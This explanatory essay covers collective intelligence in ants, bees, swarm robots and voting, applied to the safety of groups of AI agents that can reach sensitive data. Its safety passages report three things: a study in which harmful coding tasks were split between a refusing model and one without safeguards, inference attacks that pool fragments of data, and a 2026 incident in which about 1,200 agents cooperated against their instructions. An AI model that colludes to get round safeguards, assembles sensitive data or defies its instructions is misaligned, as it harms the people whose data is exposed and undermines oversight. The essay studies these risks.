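# Groups of simple agents that behave intelligently, and the risk when they can reach sensitive data

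## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or reach goals that its members could not manage separately. Biologists study it in ants, bees and termites, whose colonies find food and build large nests without a leader directing them. Engineers have tried for decades to reproduce it in machines, and Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989 for robotic systems. The subject now also includes groups of AI programs that divide up a task and exchange messages about it.

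The claim has two parts. First, a group of agents can behave as if it were intelligent, even though each agent follows simple rules and sees only a little of what is going on. Second, this matters for safety once the group can reach sensitive data, because it may then work out or pass on information that nobody meant it to have.

The words "as if" set a modest standard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses a notion of intelligence based on how well an individual or a group solves problems and achieves goals. By that measure, an ant colony can be more intelligent than an ant, and the claim doesn't require the colony to understand or feel anything.

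### Agents, simple agents and AI agents

An agent is anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on them, such as an ant, a warehouse robot or a program that trades shares. A simple agent has few rules, little memory or a narrow task, relative to what its group achieves.

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. By itself, it produces only text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the software that turns such a model into an agent. One part, which they call the harness, runs a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts by writing out a request (open this file, run this search), and observes the result,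 which the harness feeds back to it as text. The loop repeats until the task is complete. Another part, the scaffold, supplies the tools, which might include files, web access, a memory or a connection to a company's database. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an agent, because the loop allows it to try something, see that it failed and try something else.

When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They make no claim about human-like understanding or intent. The same convention is useful for groups of agents.

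Unlike an ant, an AI agent is simple only in comparison with its group. By mid-2026 the strongest agents could complete software tasks that take a human professional an hour or more, with an 80% success rate, according to measurements by the evaluation organization METR that Reid and colleagues reproduce. Within a group, such an agent might check one file out of thousands, without seeing the rest, while the group searches the whole program.

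Almost anything looks simple next to a sufficiently impressive group, so calling the members simple tells you very little about how they will behave together. For the same reason, findings about ants need care when applied to AI agents. An AI agent can do something very like reading another agent's message, weighing the plan in it and deciding to join in, which an ant cannot do. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such differences could make it easier for groups of advanced AI agents to start acting as a unit, because these agents can share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour more readily than simpler ones.

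### Emergence

Emergence occurs when a whole shows a property or behaviour that none of its parts shows alone. The classic statement is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an article by a physicist for other scientists. Anderson fully accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter. He rejected the converse, which he named the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could start from them and rebuild everything else.

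Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so it keeps whichever of its two mirror-image forms it started with. The same laws govern all three molecules, but once a molecule is large enough, being "left-handed" becomes a lasting property. Knowing the laws does not make such properties easy to foresee. Anderson says physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity (the flow of current without resistance) for 30 years before anyone explained it.

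He cautioned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in physics and how it appears in biology or culture, except that it is generally feasible to take a system apart and close to impossible to predict it from its parts. So the article gives us a reason to expect surprises from large groups of agents, but it doesn't help us predict what they will be.

A more exact definition comes from philosophy. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". This means one has to run the system step by step to find out what it will do. Strong emergence, by contrast, is the idea that a whole has causal power over its parts that the parts and their interactions do not account for. Bedau finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and cannot point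 to a thriving science that uses it.

His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. That is the entire rulebook. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, behaves like this (# is alive, a dot is dead):

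```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

After four steps the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right, and it will keep travelling like this forever unless something blocks it. No cell moves, because each one only switches on or off according to its neighbours, and none of the rules involves motion. Travelling is a behaviour of the pattern as a whole, which makes the glider about the smallest clear case of emergence.

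A single glider is not a case of weak emergence in Bedau's strict sense, however, because it is so regular that anyone who has followed it for four steps can say where it will be after four thousand. Finding out whether a given jumble of cells will produce a glider generally does take a simulation. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, grows irregularly, emits gliders, and after 1,103 steps settles into a stable arrangement that just fits a region of 51 by 109 cells. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to learn this was to let the pattern run, though he concedes that he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible for it. A similar limit has been proved for Life in general. Conway showed that one can build a universal computer out of gliders and other patterns, so no procedure can determine, for every starting position, whether it will ever settle down.

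If a group of AI agents is like this, someone could read and understand every instruction given to every member and still not know what the group will do without running it. They would also learn less from running it than from running Life, where the starting position determines everything that follows. Bedau notes that predicting a system with outside influences or chance events requires those as inputs too. A group of agents on the internet has both, so a clean test run is evidence about that run and perhaps similar ones.

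Berenstain later tightened the definition in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, arguing that the large-scale behaviour must be compressible as well as need simulation. Behaviour is compressible if a description much shorter than a full list of the parts captures it, such as "a glider heading down and to the right". A screen of patternless flicker may also need simulating, but it has no such short description. The added condition fits the cases that matter here, because when a group appears to solve a problem, its behaviour can be described briefly.

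### Accumulation, and a test for the difference

Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergence from accumulation, such as a hundred people with buckets carrying a hundred times as much water as one person. Their example of emergence is an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) split harmful programming jobs between a capable language model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one with its safeguards disabled. The capable model got the difficult, innocent-looking parts, and the weaker one got the rest. Each model alone generated vulnerable code successfully less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

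Whether this is "mere" accumulation is debatable, because later in the same report Hammond and colleagues use the same kind of case as their simplest example of a group with capabilities that no individual has. The distinction they drew between the two categories is evidently hard to maintain. It may not matter much for safety, because the vulnerable code works equally well under either label. The part of the claim about sensitive data can hold even when there is no emergence in the strict philosophical sense.

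Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a definition that suits engineers better. Let $\pi_i$ stand for the way agent $i$ chooses its actions, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a specification, a condition that a behaviour either meets or fails. The symbol $\otimes$ means running the agents together, and $\wedge$ means "and". A system of $N$ agents then shows emergence when

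$$\mathcal{F}(\pi_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes \pi_N) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N)$$

Under this definition, checking the group gives a different result from checking its members separately. The group may pass a test that every member fails, as a termite colony can, or fail one that every member passes. Altmann and colleagues built small grid worlds to show the failures. In one, two agents must pass through the same narrow gap from opposite directions to reach their targets. Each works out its route without taking the other into account, so the routes work separately but conflict when both agents move. The problem occurred both with agents that planned their routes and with agents that learned them. The definition applies only to behaviour covered by the specification, so it misses any group behaviour that nobody thought to write a condition for.

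### Capabilities and goals

Hammond and colleagues worry about two kinds of emergence, emergent capabilities and emergent goals, and illustrate both with termites. An emergent capability is something a group can do that no member can do alone. For example, a termite colony builds mounds proficiently, though a single termite may be unable to build one. An emergent goal is a goal that predicts what the group does, even if no member holds it. It may be unreasonable to describe one termite as having the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony lets us predict much of what the colony will do.

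This deliberately minimal notion of a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who ascribes goals to a system only where doing so helps to predict it. A group can have a capability without having a goal. For example, Hammond and colleagues imagine separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals, which together could design dangerous new compounds. They also imagine moderation bots on a social network, each instructed only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts, whose combined effect is to push users' political views steadily in one direction. That group seems to have an aim that someone inspecting the bots individually would not find.

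Both examples are hypothetical because, in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, had acted as an agent in its own right. They called this collective agency, and noted that it was the only topic in their report without a case study. They did know of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination. A possible example among advanced agents has appeared since then. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated against their instructions, and William Anderson (2026) suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one could consider this swarm an agent itself. This does not settle whether the swarm passes a formal test of agency.

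### Why sensitive data belongs in the same claim

Sensitive data means information, such as health records, passwords or unpublished prices, whose disclosure can harm a person or an organisation. The claim covers both sensitive data and collective intelligence because people usually set permissions and run safety tests for each agent separately.

Permissions are set agent by agent partly because the scaffold determines what each agent can reach. The natural way to control access is therefore to decide which tools each agent gets. A clinic might give its booking agent the appointment calendar and its payments agent the accounts. The harness can also require human approval before certain actions, but that too applies to the individual agent inside it. Where the agents belong to several organisations, there may be nobody who can set permissions for the whole group. Reid and colleagues warn that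 failures can then arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach.

Testing has followed the same pattern. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, developers and evaluators tested the security of the most advanced models only as individual systems. Little had changed by August 2026. William Anderson looked at system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for new models. Apart from some basic group tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, he found one multi-agent evaluation in use, Vending Bench Arena, a business contest between agents.

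Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that safe agents do not always make a safe group, so checking each agent individually is not enough. New abilities that emerge in a group may be dangerous in themselves, they argue, and because these abilities are hard to predict, nobody will have prepared for them. Hammond and colleagues point to inference attacks, in which several parties with limited access each gather a fragment of data and then combine them. Every agent stays within its permissions, but the group ends up with information that no one agreed to give it.

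## How do ants, bees and simple robots solve problems together?

Insects looking for food or shelter each contribute only a small part of what the group learns, like the parties to an inference attack. Their colonies are a good place to study how this happens, because biologists can watch individual insects, change one condition at a time and measure the effect. Engineers have also built robots that use several of the insects' methods, which is a good test of whether biologists have understood those methods.

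### Coordination through traces

In the 1940s and 1950s the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé studied how termites build. He saw that a termite reacts to particular features of the structure, and that its reaction changes the structure, which prompts more work by the same termite or another one. In 1959 he named this stigmergy. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, quote his summary that "workers are stimulated by the performance they have achieved". They write that stigmergy differs from other communication because the insects exchange information by altering their surroundings, and because the information is local, so only an insect that visits the spot can pick it up. AI agents can coordinate in the same way when one writes a shared file and another opens it later.

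One example is how termites build pillars in their nests. In a 1997 article on self-organisation in social insects, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues describe how *Macrotermes* workers carry soil pellets that they have mixed with a pheromone, a chemical that affects other members of the species. At first the workers drop their pellets at random. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its scent attracts more workers, whose pellets make the heap even more attractive.

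Termites build pillars only when the group is large enough. With too few termites, the scent fades between visits and the pellets stay scattered. Each termite follows the same rules in both cases, so the pillars appear purely because the group has grown. A test with a few agents can therefore miss behavior that starts only above a certain number.

Bonabeau and colleagues name four ingredients that such processes share. Positive feedback makes a choice more likely each time a member makes it, as when ants follow a trail and add scent to it. Negative feedback limits this, for example when the colony runs out of spare foragers, the food runs out, or the ants crowd each other at the source. Randomness matters because an ant that loses the trail may find a new food source, and because small accidents give the positive feedback something to amplify. The fourth ingredient is a large number of interactions.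 A lone ant can maintain a trail if the scent lasts long enough, but a trail usually needs a minimum density of ants that respond to each other's marks as well as their own.

Honeybee combs show how much order these ingredients can produce. A typical comb has young bees, or brood, in the middle, a ring of pollen around them and honey outside that. In the simulation that Bonabeau and colleagues describe, this pattern forms without any bee having a notion of rings. The queen wanders and lays most of her eggs near cells that already hold brood. Workers put honey and pollen into any empty cell, and they bring in four times as much honey as pollen. They take out about 60% of the honey and 95% of the pollen, mostly from cells close to the brood. Far from the centre, pollen cells empty and then usually fill with honey, because more honey arrives. Next to the brood, cells empty so often that there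 is always room for pollen.

Some insect building instead follows a template, a pattern that exists before the work starts. The chamber around a *Macrotermes* queen is built this way. The queen gives off a pheromone that weakens with distance, and workers put down soil only where its concentration is within a certain range. When experimenters moved a freshly killed queen to a new position, workers built walls along the outline of her body, at a roughly constant distance from it. They did not do this around a wax dummy. Building from a template takes only a few workers and has one possible outcome, whereas a self-organised process needs many workers and may end in any of several stable states, depending on small chance events early on.

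### The double bridge

The best-known demonstration of this sensitivity to accidents comes from experiments with Argentine ants by Jean-Louis Deneubourg's research group in Brussels. The researchers connected a nest to a food source by a bridge that split into two branches and then rejoined. Von Thienen (2016), in *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants*, reports the results that Goss and colleagues published in 1989. When the branches were equally long, the ants usually favored one of them instead of splitting evenly. More than 80% used the first branch in 10 of the 26 runs, and more than 80% used the other in 13. In the remaining three runs, neither branch drew that large a share.

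When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80% of the ants took the short one in 13 of 14 runs. No ant needs to compare the two lengths. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) explains that the first ants to get back to the nest are those that took the short branch both ways. The short branch therefore carries scent at both ends before the long one does, and the ants that set out next tend to follow it.

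Deneubourg's group described the choice at the fork with a formula. If $A$ ants have already crossed the first branch and $B$ the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}$$

The researchers fit the constants $k$ and $n$ to data. Dorigo and colleagues report a very good fit with $k$ about 20 and $n$ about 2. After 10 crossings of the first branch and none of the second, these values give $30^2/(30^2+20^2) = 900/1300$, or about 0.69. The table adds other cases and shows what would happen if ants responded in simple proportion, with $n = 1$.

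| Earlier crossings, first and second branch | P(A) with n = 1 | P(A) with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50 and 10 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 500 and 100 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The constant $k$ works like 20 imaginary ants that have already crossed each branch. It keeps the early choices close to 50-50, so a lead of one ant raises the probability only to 0.52. The exponent $n$ determines whether a lead tends to grow. Once so many ants have crossed that $k$ no longer matters, if 60% of them used the first branch, the next ant uses it with probability 0.60 when $n = 1$, which keeps the split about the same. When $n = 2$, the probability is 0.69, so the lead tends to grow until nearly all the ants use one branch. If $n$ were 1, about two colonies in three would settle with between 42% and 58% of their ants on the first branch, showing no strong preference.

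Von Thienen objects that earlier researchers chose the formula's constants to match the behaviour of whole colonies rather than individual ants, and that the match was still poor. Only about 66% of simulated colonies sent more than 80% of their ants down the short branch, compared with 93% of real ones. He and his colleagues measured how ants respond to known concentrations of pheromone and found an exponent of 1.06, which means the response is nearly proportional to the concentration. With realistic values, the original formula no longer reproduces the bridge results. A model based on perception research does, if it also accounts for Argentine ants laying more pheromone on the way home from food than on the way out.

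That leaves a puzzle about how ants that respond almost proportionally can produce such lopsided colonies. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, suggest an answer. They filmed ants in an empty arena, estimated the scent at each point from the number of ants that had already passed, and analysed about 600,000 small movements. An ant's average turning angle $\alpha$ depended on the scent to its left, $L$, and to its right, $R$:

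$$\alpha = c\,\frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

Here $c$ is a constant of roughly 35 degrees. Only the ratio matters, so an ant turns as much for 20 units against 10 as for 200 against 100. This is Weber's law, which also holds for human judgements of loudness and length. An ant also turns at random as it walks, by about as much as it steers. But it takes many steps on its way to a fork, each slightly biased towards the stronger scent. The random turns partly cancel out while the bias adds up, so by the time the ant arrives, a small difference in scent has become a large difference in the odds of taking each branch. When Perna and colleagues simulated ants like this on a bridge, about 70% ended up on one branch. That is a smaller share than in the real experiments, though they caution that their measurements come from open ground, where ants have no walls to follow.

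So the steep rule describes the colony on its bridge, and each ant follows a gentler one. A formula can fit a group's behaviour even when its members don't follow it.

### How honeybees choose a home

Bees recruit each other by dancing instead of laying trails, which changes how the group divides between food sources. Bonabeau and colleagues report in the 1997 article that a honeybee colony with two identical food sources at the same distance uses both equally, whereas ants that lay trails end up mostly at one. An even split is fine for collecting nectar but a serious problem for a swarm moving to a new nest, because all the bees and their only queen must go to the same place.

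A swarm forms in spring, when several thousand workers leave the hive with their queen and gather in a cluster nearby. Several hundred of the oldest bees go out as scouts. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees where it is. She dances longer for a better site, according to Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances*. Some of the bees that follow her dance inspect the site and then dance for it themselves, so a good site gains supporters faster than a poor one. The swarm's choice is made when the number of scouts supporting one site reaches a threshold, called the quorum. Scouts then make a piping sound, the other bees warm up for flight, and the swarm leaves. No bee has to count the supporters of the losing site, as a majority vote would require.

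Scouts also interfere with each other, though Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, long thought this race was the full explanation. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011), Seeley and five colleagues recorded bees butting their heads against dancers while giving a short vibrating beep. One of these stop signals usually has no visible effect, but dancers that received several gave up after about 36 seconds on average. The signals seem to cause dancers to stop, because even in long dances they bunched up near the end. If signals and endings simply both became more likely as a dance went on, a long dance should have collected many signals around its middle.

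To find out which scouts were stopping which dancers, the researchers took two swarms, one after the other, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While the swarms were still deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from their own. Once the piping had begun, they received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, roughly as expected if scouts were butting dancers regardless of colour. In a further test, the researchers gave two swarms only one box each, so there were few rival dancers to stop. Only 26% of dancers received a stop signal before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

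Scouts therefore first stop rival dancers and later stop all dancing, which helps bring everyone back to the cluster before it flies. Seeley and his colleagues compared mathematical models in which bees stop either all dancers or mainly their rivals. National Geographic's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that the simulated bees agreed on one of two sites only if the factions could selectively silence each other. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers observed stop signals in real swarms but did not remove them, so the claim that the signals prevent deadlock rests on the model.

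In the same model, support for a site fades unless scouts keep renewing it. A scout that stops dancing for a site soon stops visiting it too. Seeley remarked in the Cornell Daily Sun's *Honeybee Democracy* (2012) that a swarm tends to settle on the best site even if it discovers a poorer one first, and this fading probably helps explain why. Ants on a bridge are much worse than bees at abandoning an early choice.

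### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Ants and bees face different problems from humans, so one can't usually say how much they gain from working in groups. Tabea Dreyer and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel found a task that both ants and people can do. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (*PNAS*, December 2024), they had both species move a T-shaped load through three chambers and two narrow gaps. The load fits through only after a particular series of turns, some of which lead away from the exit. The researchers scaled the maze to each species and group size. Ants worked alone, in groups of about 7 and in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of 6 to 9 and in groups of 26.

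The ants did better in larger groups. A single ant shows no sign of understanding the shape of the problem, but a large group pulling in one direction keeps going that way for a while, even after hitting a wall. It slides along the wall until it reaches an opening, whereas a small group is more likely to turn back and repeat a failed attempt. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory that exists in the group's shared direction of pull rather than in any individual ant.

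People outperformed ants on average because they could look at the maze and rule out most moves. But larger groups of people did not improve the way larger groups of ants had. When the researchers banned talking and gestures and had participants wear masks and sunglasses, groups did worse than individuals. They could not discuss a plan, so they settled on the most obvious move, pulling the load straight towards the exit. In some of these trials, the ants did better than the people.

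The ants share one aim, pull with similar force and have no competing plans to reconcile, which gave them an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. When the members of a group can each form their own plan, they need a way to settle on one, and without it their abilities may get in the way. In this respect, AI agents are more like the people than the ants, although they can exchange far more information than the people could in masks and sunglasses.

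### Machines that use the same methods

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, which showed that a simulated flock can move realistically without a leader or a choreographer. Each simulated bird, which he called a boid, responds only to its near neighbours. It steers to avoid hitting them, tries to match their speed and direction, and moves towards the middle of the group it can see. When these rules conflict, avoiding collisions comes first. The resulting flock turns together, splits around obstacles and closes up again. Its movement looks purposeful, but the rules don't give it a destination, so to send it to a particular place Reynolds had to add a "migratory urge" towards a point that the animator chose.

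Construction is harder, because a mistake at the bottom of a wall can make the top impossible to build. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014), Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal presented TERMES, a team of small climbing robots that carry bricks one at a time. Software turns a user's picture of the finished structure into a one-way route over the building site and rules for when a robot may add a brick. Each robot climbs along the route, senses the height of the bricks around it, and adds its own brick if the local pattern allows, then climbs off to fetch another. The rules ensure that no robot meets a step too high to climb or a gap too tight to fill. The robots do not communicate with each other or follow a schedule, and if one breaks down and can be cleared away, the rest can finish the job.

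Werfel and colleagues proved that any team following these rules will build the structure in the picture, though the order of the bricks differs each time. They demonstrated this with three physical robots. Unlike with the Game of Life, we can know what TERMES will produce without running it, because the designers worked backwards from the result and accept only structures for which the software can find a suitable route. The guarantee depends on the robots having a picture, which real termites don't need.

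The same year, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Nagpal used far more robots in *Programmable Self-Assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm*. Their 1,024 Kilobots are about three centimetres wide, move by vibrating on stiff legs, and exchange infrared messages with robots a few body lengths away. The robots arranged themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K, taking around 12 hours per shape. They started in a packed crowd next to four stationary "seed" robots that marked the origin of a coordinate system. Robots at the edge of the crowd moved first, travelling around its outside. Each calculated its position from its distance to neighbours whose positions were already established, and stopped at a suitable place inside the shape.

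Kilobots are cheap and unreliable, and with a thousand of them some will always stall or drift, so the programme had robots watch for neighbours that had stopped moving properly. The swarm could tolerate these faults, though the shapes were often slightly warped. Here, too, people supplied the goal. The researchers gave every robot the same picture of the shape and placed the seed robots by hand.

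Matthew Devlin and colleagues built a more recent swarm that behaves like a material, described in *Material-like robotic collectives with spatiotemporal control of strength and shape* (*Science*, February 2025). They were inspired by the way cells push past each other in an embryo. Each disc-shaped robot has motorised gears around its edge that push against its neighbours, and magnets that hold the group together. When the robots push, they slide past each other and the group flows like a liquid. When they stop, it hardens. A group of about 20 could form a structure, repair itself and support 700 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult and 500 times the weight of one robot, before the researchers made it "melt" again. A single robot can't be liquid or solid in this sense, so the behaviour is emergent by almost any definition. However, the instructions come from outside the group. Light falls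 on all the robots at once, and its polarisation determines which way each one pushes.

In all of these systems, the designers supplied the goal, as a destination, a picture or a beam of light, and the robots worked out who would do what through local coordination. Evolution has played a similar part for insects by keeping the rules that helped colonies get food and shelter in the past. The robots are therefore strong evidence that simple agents can carry out a complicated task together, but they give little reason to think that such a group will come up with a task of its own.

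### When the rules stop working

Rules that worked well enough in the past can fail badly in a new situation. In 18 runs of the double bridge experiment, for example, the Brussels researchers first gave a colony only the long branch, then opened one half as long 30 minutes later. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz report that the colonies kept using the long branch.

The choice rule shows why. Suppose that 100 ants have crossed the long branch before the short one opens. The next ant takes the short branch with probability $20^2/(20^2+120^2)$, or 1 in 37. Meanwhile, the ants that take the long branch add more scent to it. Each ant behaves just as it did when the colony found the short path. The feedback that led the colony to settle on one branch now keeps it on the long one, and this species' scent fades too slowly for the colony to switch.

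Black garden ants, *Lasius niger*, escape the same trap. In the 1997 article, Bonabeau and colleagues describe how an ant halfway along the long branch often notices that it is heading almost at right angles to where it wants to go, and makes a U-turn. This small amount of individual memory, combined with trail-following, is enough for the colony to pick the short branch reliably, even if it opens late. So a group that has locked onto a bad choice can recover if it has members who check the direction for themselves.

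Computer scientists found another remedy when they turned trail-following into a method for solving mathematical problems, known as ant colony optimisation. A standard example is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Simulated ants each complete a tour, and tend to choose links that are short and carry a lot of artificial pheromone. After each round, the pheromone $\tau_{ij}$ on the link between cities $i$ and $j$ changes as follows:

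$$\tau_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\tau_{ij} + \sum_{k} \frac{Q}{L_k}$$

The sum covers every ant $k$ that used the link. $Q$ is a constant and $L_k$ is the length of that ant's whole tour, so links in short tours gain more. $\rho$ is the share of pheromone that evaporates in each round. A typical value is 0.5, far higher than in nature. At that rate, a link that no ant uses loses more than 99.9% of its pheromone in ten rounds, so an early mistake soon has little effect. Some versions also set a minimum and a maximum pheromone level for each link, so that the ants never entirely abandon an option.

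By 2000 the method was among the best available for several scheduling and routing problems, and a company in Switzerland was using it to send out petrol trucks. It performs poorly on problems generated uniformly at random, because good solutions to these have few parts in common for the pheromone to mark. Fast evaporation also has a drawback in nature. A trail that fades quickly needs more ants to maintain it, so a small colony whose bad trails fade quickly might also be unable to keep a useful one. No single evaporation rate suits every colony and environment.

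Army ants can fail more drastically. They are nearly blind and follow the scent of the ants in front, which normally holds a raiding column together over long distances. But if part of the column loses contact with the rest, its leaders may come across the trail of their own followers and join it. The ants then walk in a closed loop, and each lap strengthens the scent they are following. In 1921, the naturalist William Beebe described such a circle in British Guiana. It was about 1,200 feet around, and an ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap. The march went on for two days, and more and more ants died of exhaustion. Eventually a few stragglers wandered off the trail, and the other survivors followed them into the forest.

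## When is a group right more often than its members?

Army ants walking in a circle all follow the same scent, so adding ants to the column doesn't correct the mistake. A vote can correct mistakes because members who decide separately may be wrong about different things. How much voting helps depends on how often each member is right and how often members are wrong at the same time.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

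In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how likely a majority is to be right. Suppose that $n$ members, an odd number, vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with probability $p$, and one member's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

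The sum covers every outcome in which more than half of the votes are correct. If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and exactly two with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Larger groups do better, but only if $p$ is above one half:

| Members | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
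|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

By Condorcet's theorem, when each member's probability $p$ of being right exceeds one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. Even very weak members are enough if there are many of them. If each member is right 51% of the time, the majority is right 58% of the time in a group of 101 and about 98% of the time in a group of 10,001. When $p$ is below one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong, and the most reliable group is a single member.

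The theorem also assumes that all members are equally good. If one member is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority vote is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let the best member decide. This often happens with language models.

### Shared causes, shared mistakes

The assumption that fails most often is that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be dependent even when the voters do not influence each other. If jurors all hear the same witness lie convincingly, most of them will be wrong together, even if they never speak to one another and vote by secret ballot.

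Suppose members are right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions they face, and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the evidence is misleading. On average they are right 60% of the time, as in the table. But the majority of 101 such members is right only 75% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more members won't raise that figure, because it makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

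If the two sorts of question are treated separately, the votes are independent within each sort, but the theorem's other assumption fails because members are right less than half of the time on the misleading questions. The Encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It describes a later theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which larger groups are still more reliable if members are more often competent than not, but their reliability levels off at roughly the share of questions on which the evidence favors the correct answer.

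A standard way to measure the damage is the effective group size, the number of independent members that would be worth as much as the actual group. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, which is how much that share fluctuates from question to question:

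$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

For independent members the bracket equals 1, and the fluctuation shrinks towards nothing as the group grows. (Averaging can remove the random noise that protects private data for the same reason.) Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent members that would fluctuate as much as the real group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

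Even a small correlation between members can remove nearly all the benefit of a large group. With a correlation of $r = 0.2$, 100 members are worth only $100/20.8$, or about 4.8, independent members. A thousand are worth 4.98, and no group with that correlation can be worth more than $1/r = 5$.

The effective size is only a rough guide to accuracy, because it is based on pairs of members. The table below shows two groups, each with three members (A, B and C), answering four questions.

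| Question | Wrong in group one | Wrong in group two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | nobody |

In both groups, every member misses two questions and every pair shares one miss, as independence would predict. The correlation is therefore zero and the effective size is three. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in group one and only one right in group two.

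### How often language models err together

Voting became popular with users of language models because it is easy. In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Junyou Li and colleagues put the same question to a model many times, took the most common answer, and reported that accuracy rose with the number of samples. But the "agents" were mostly repeated runs of one model, and such runs tend to share their mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that at a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not solve the problem.

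Using different models seems more promising, since different companies train them, but they still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models in pairs and counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions both had got wrong. On a set of questions with three wrong options each, they did so 60% of the time, while random errors would coincide a third of the time. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

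Later studies have found much the same. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

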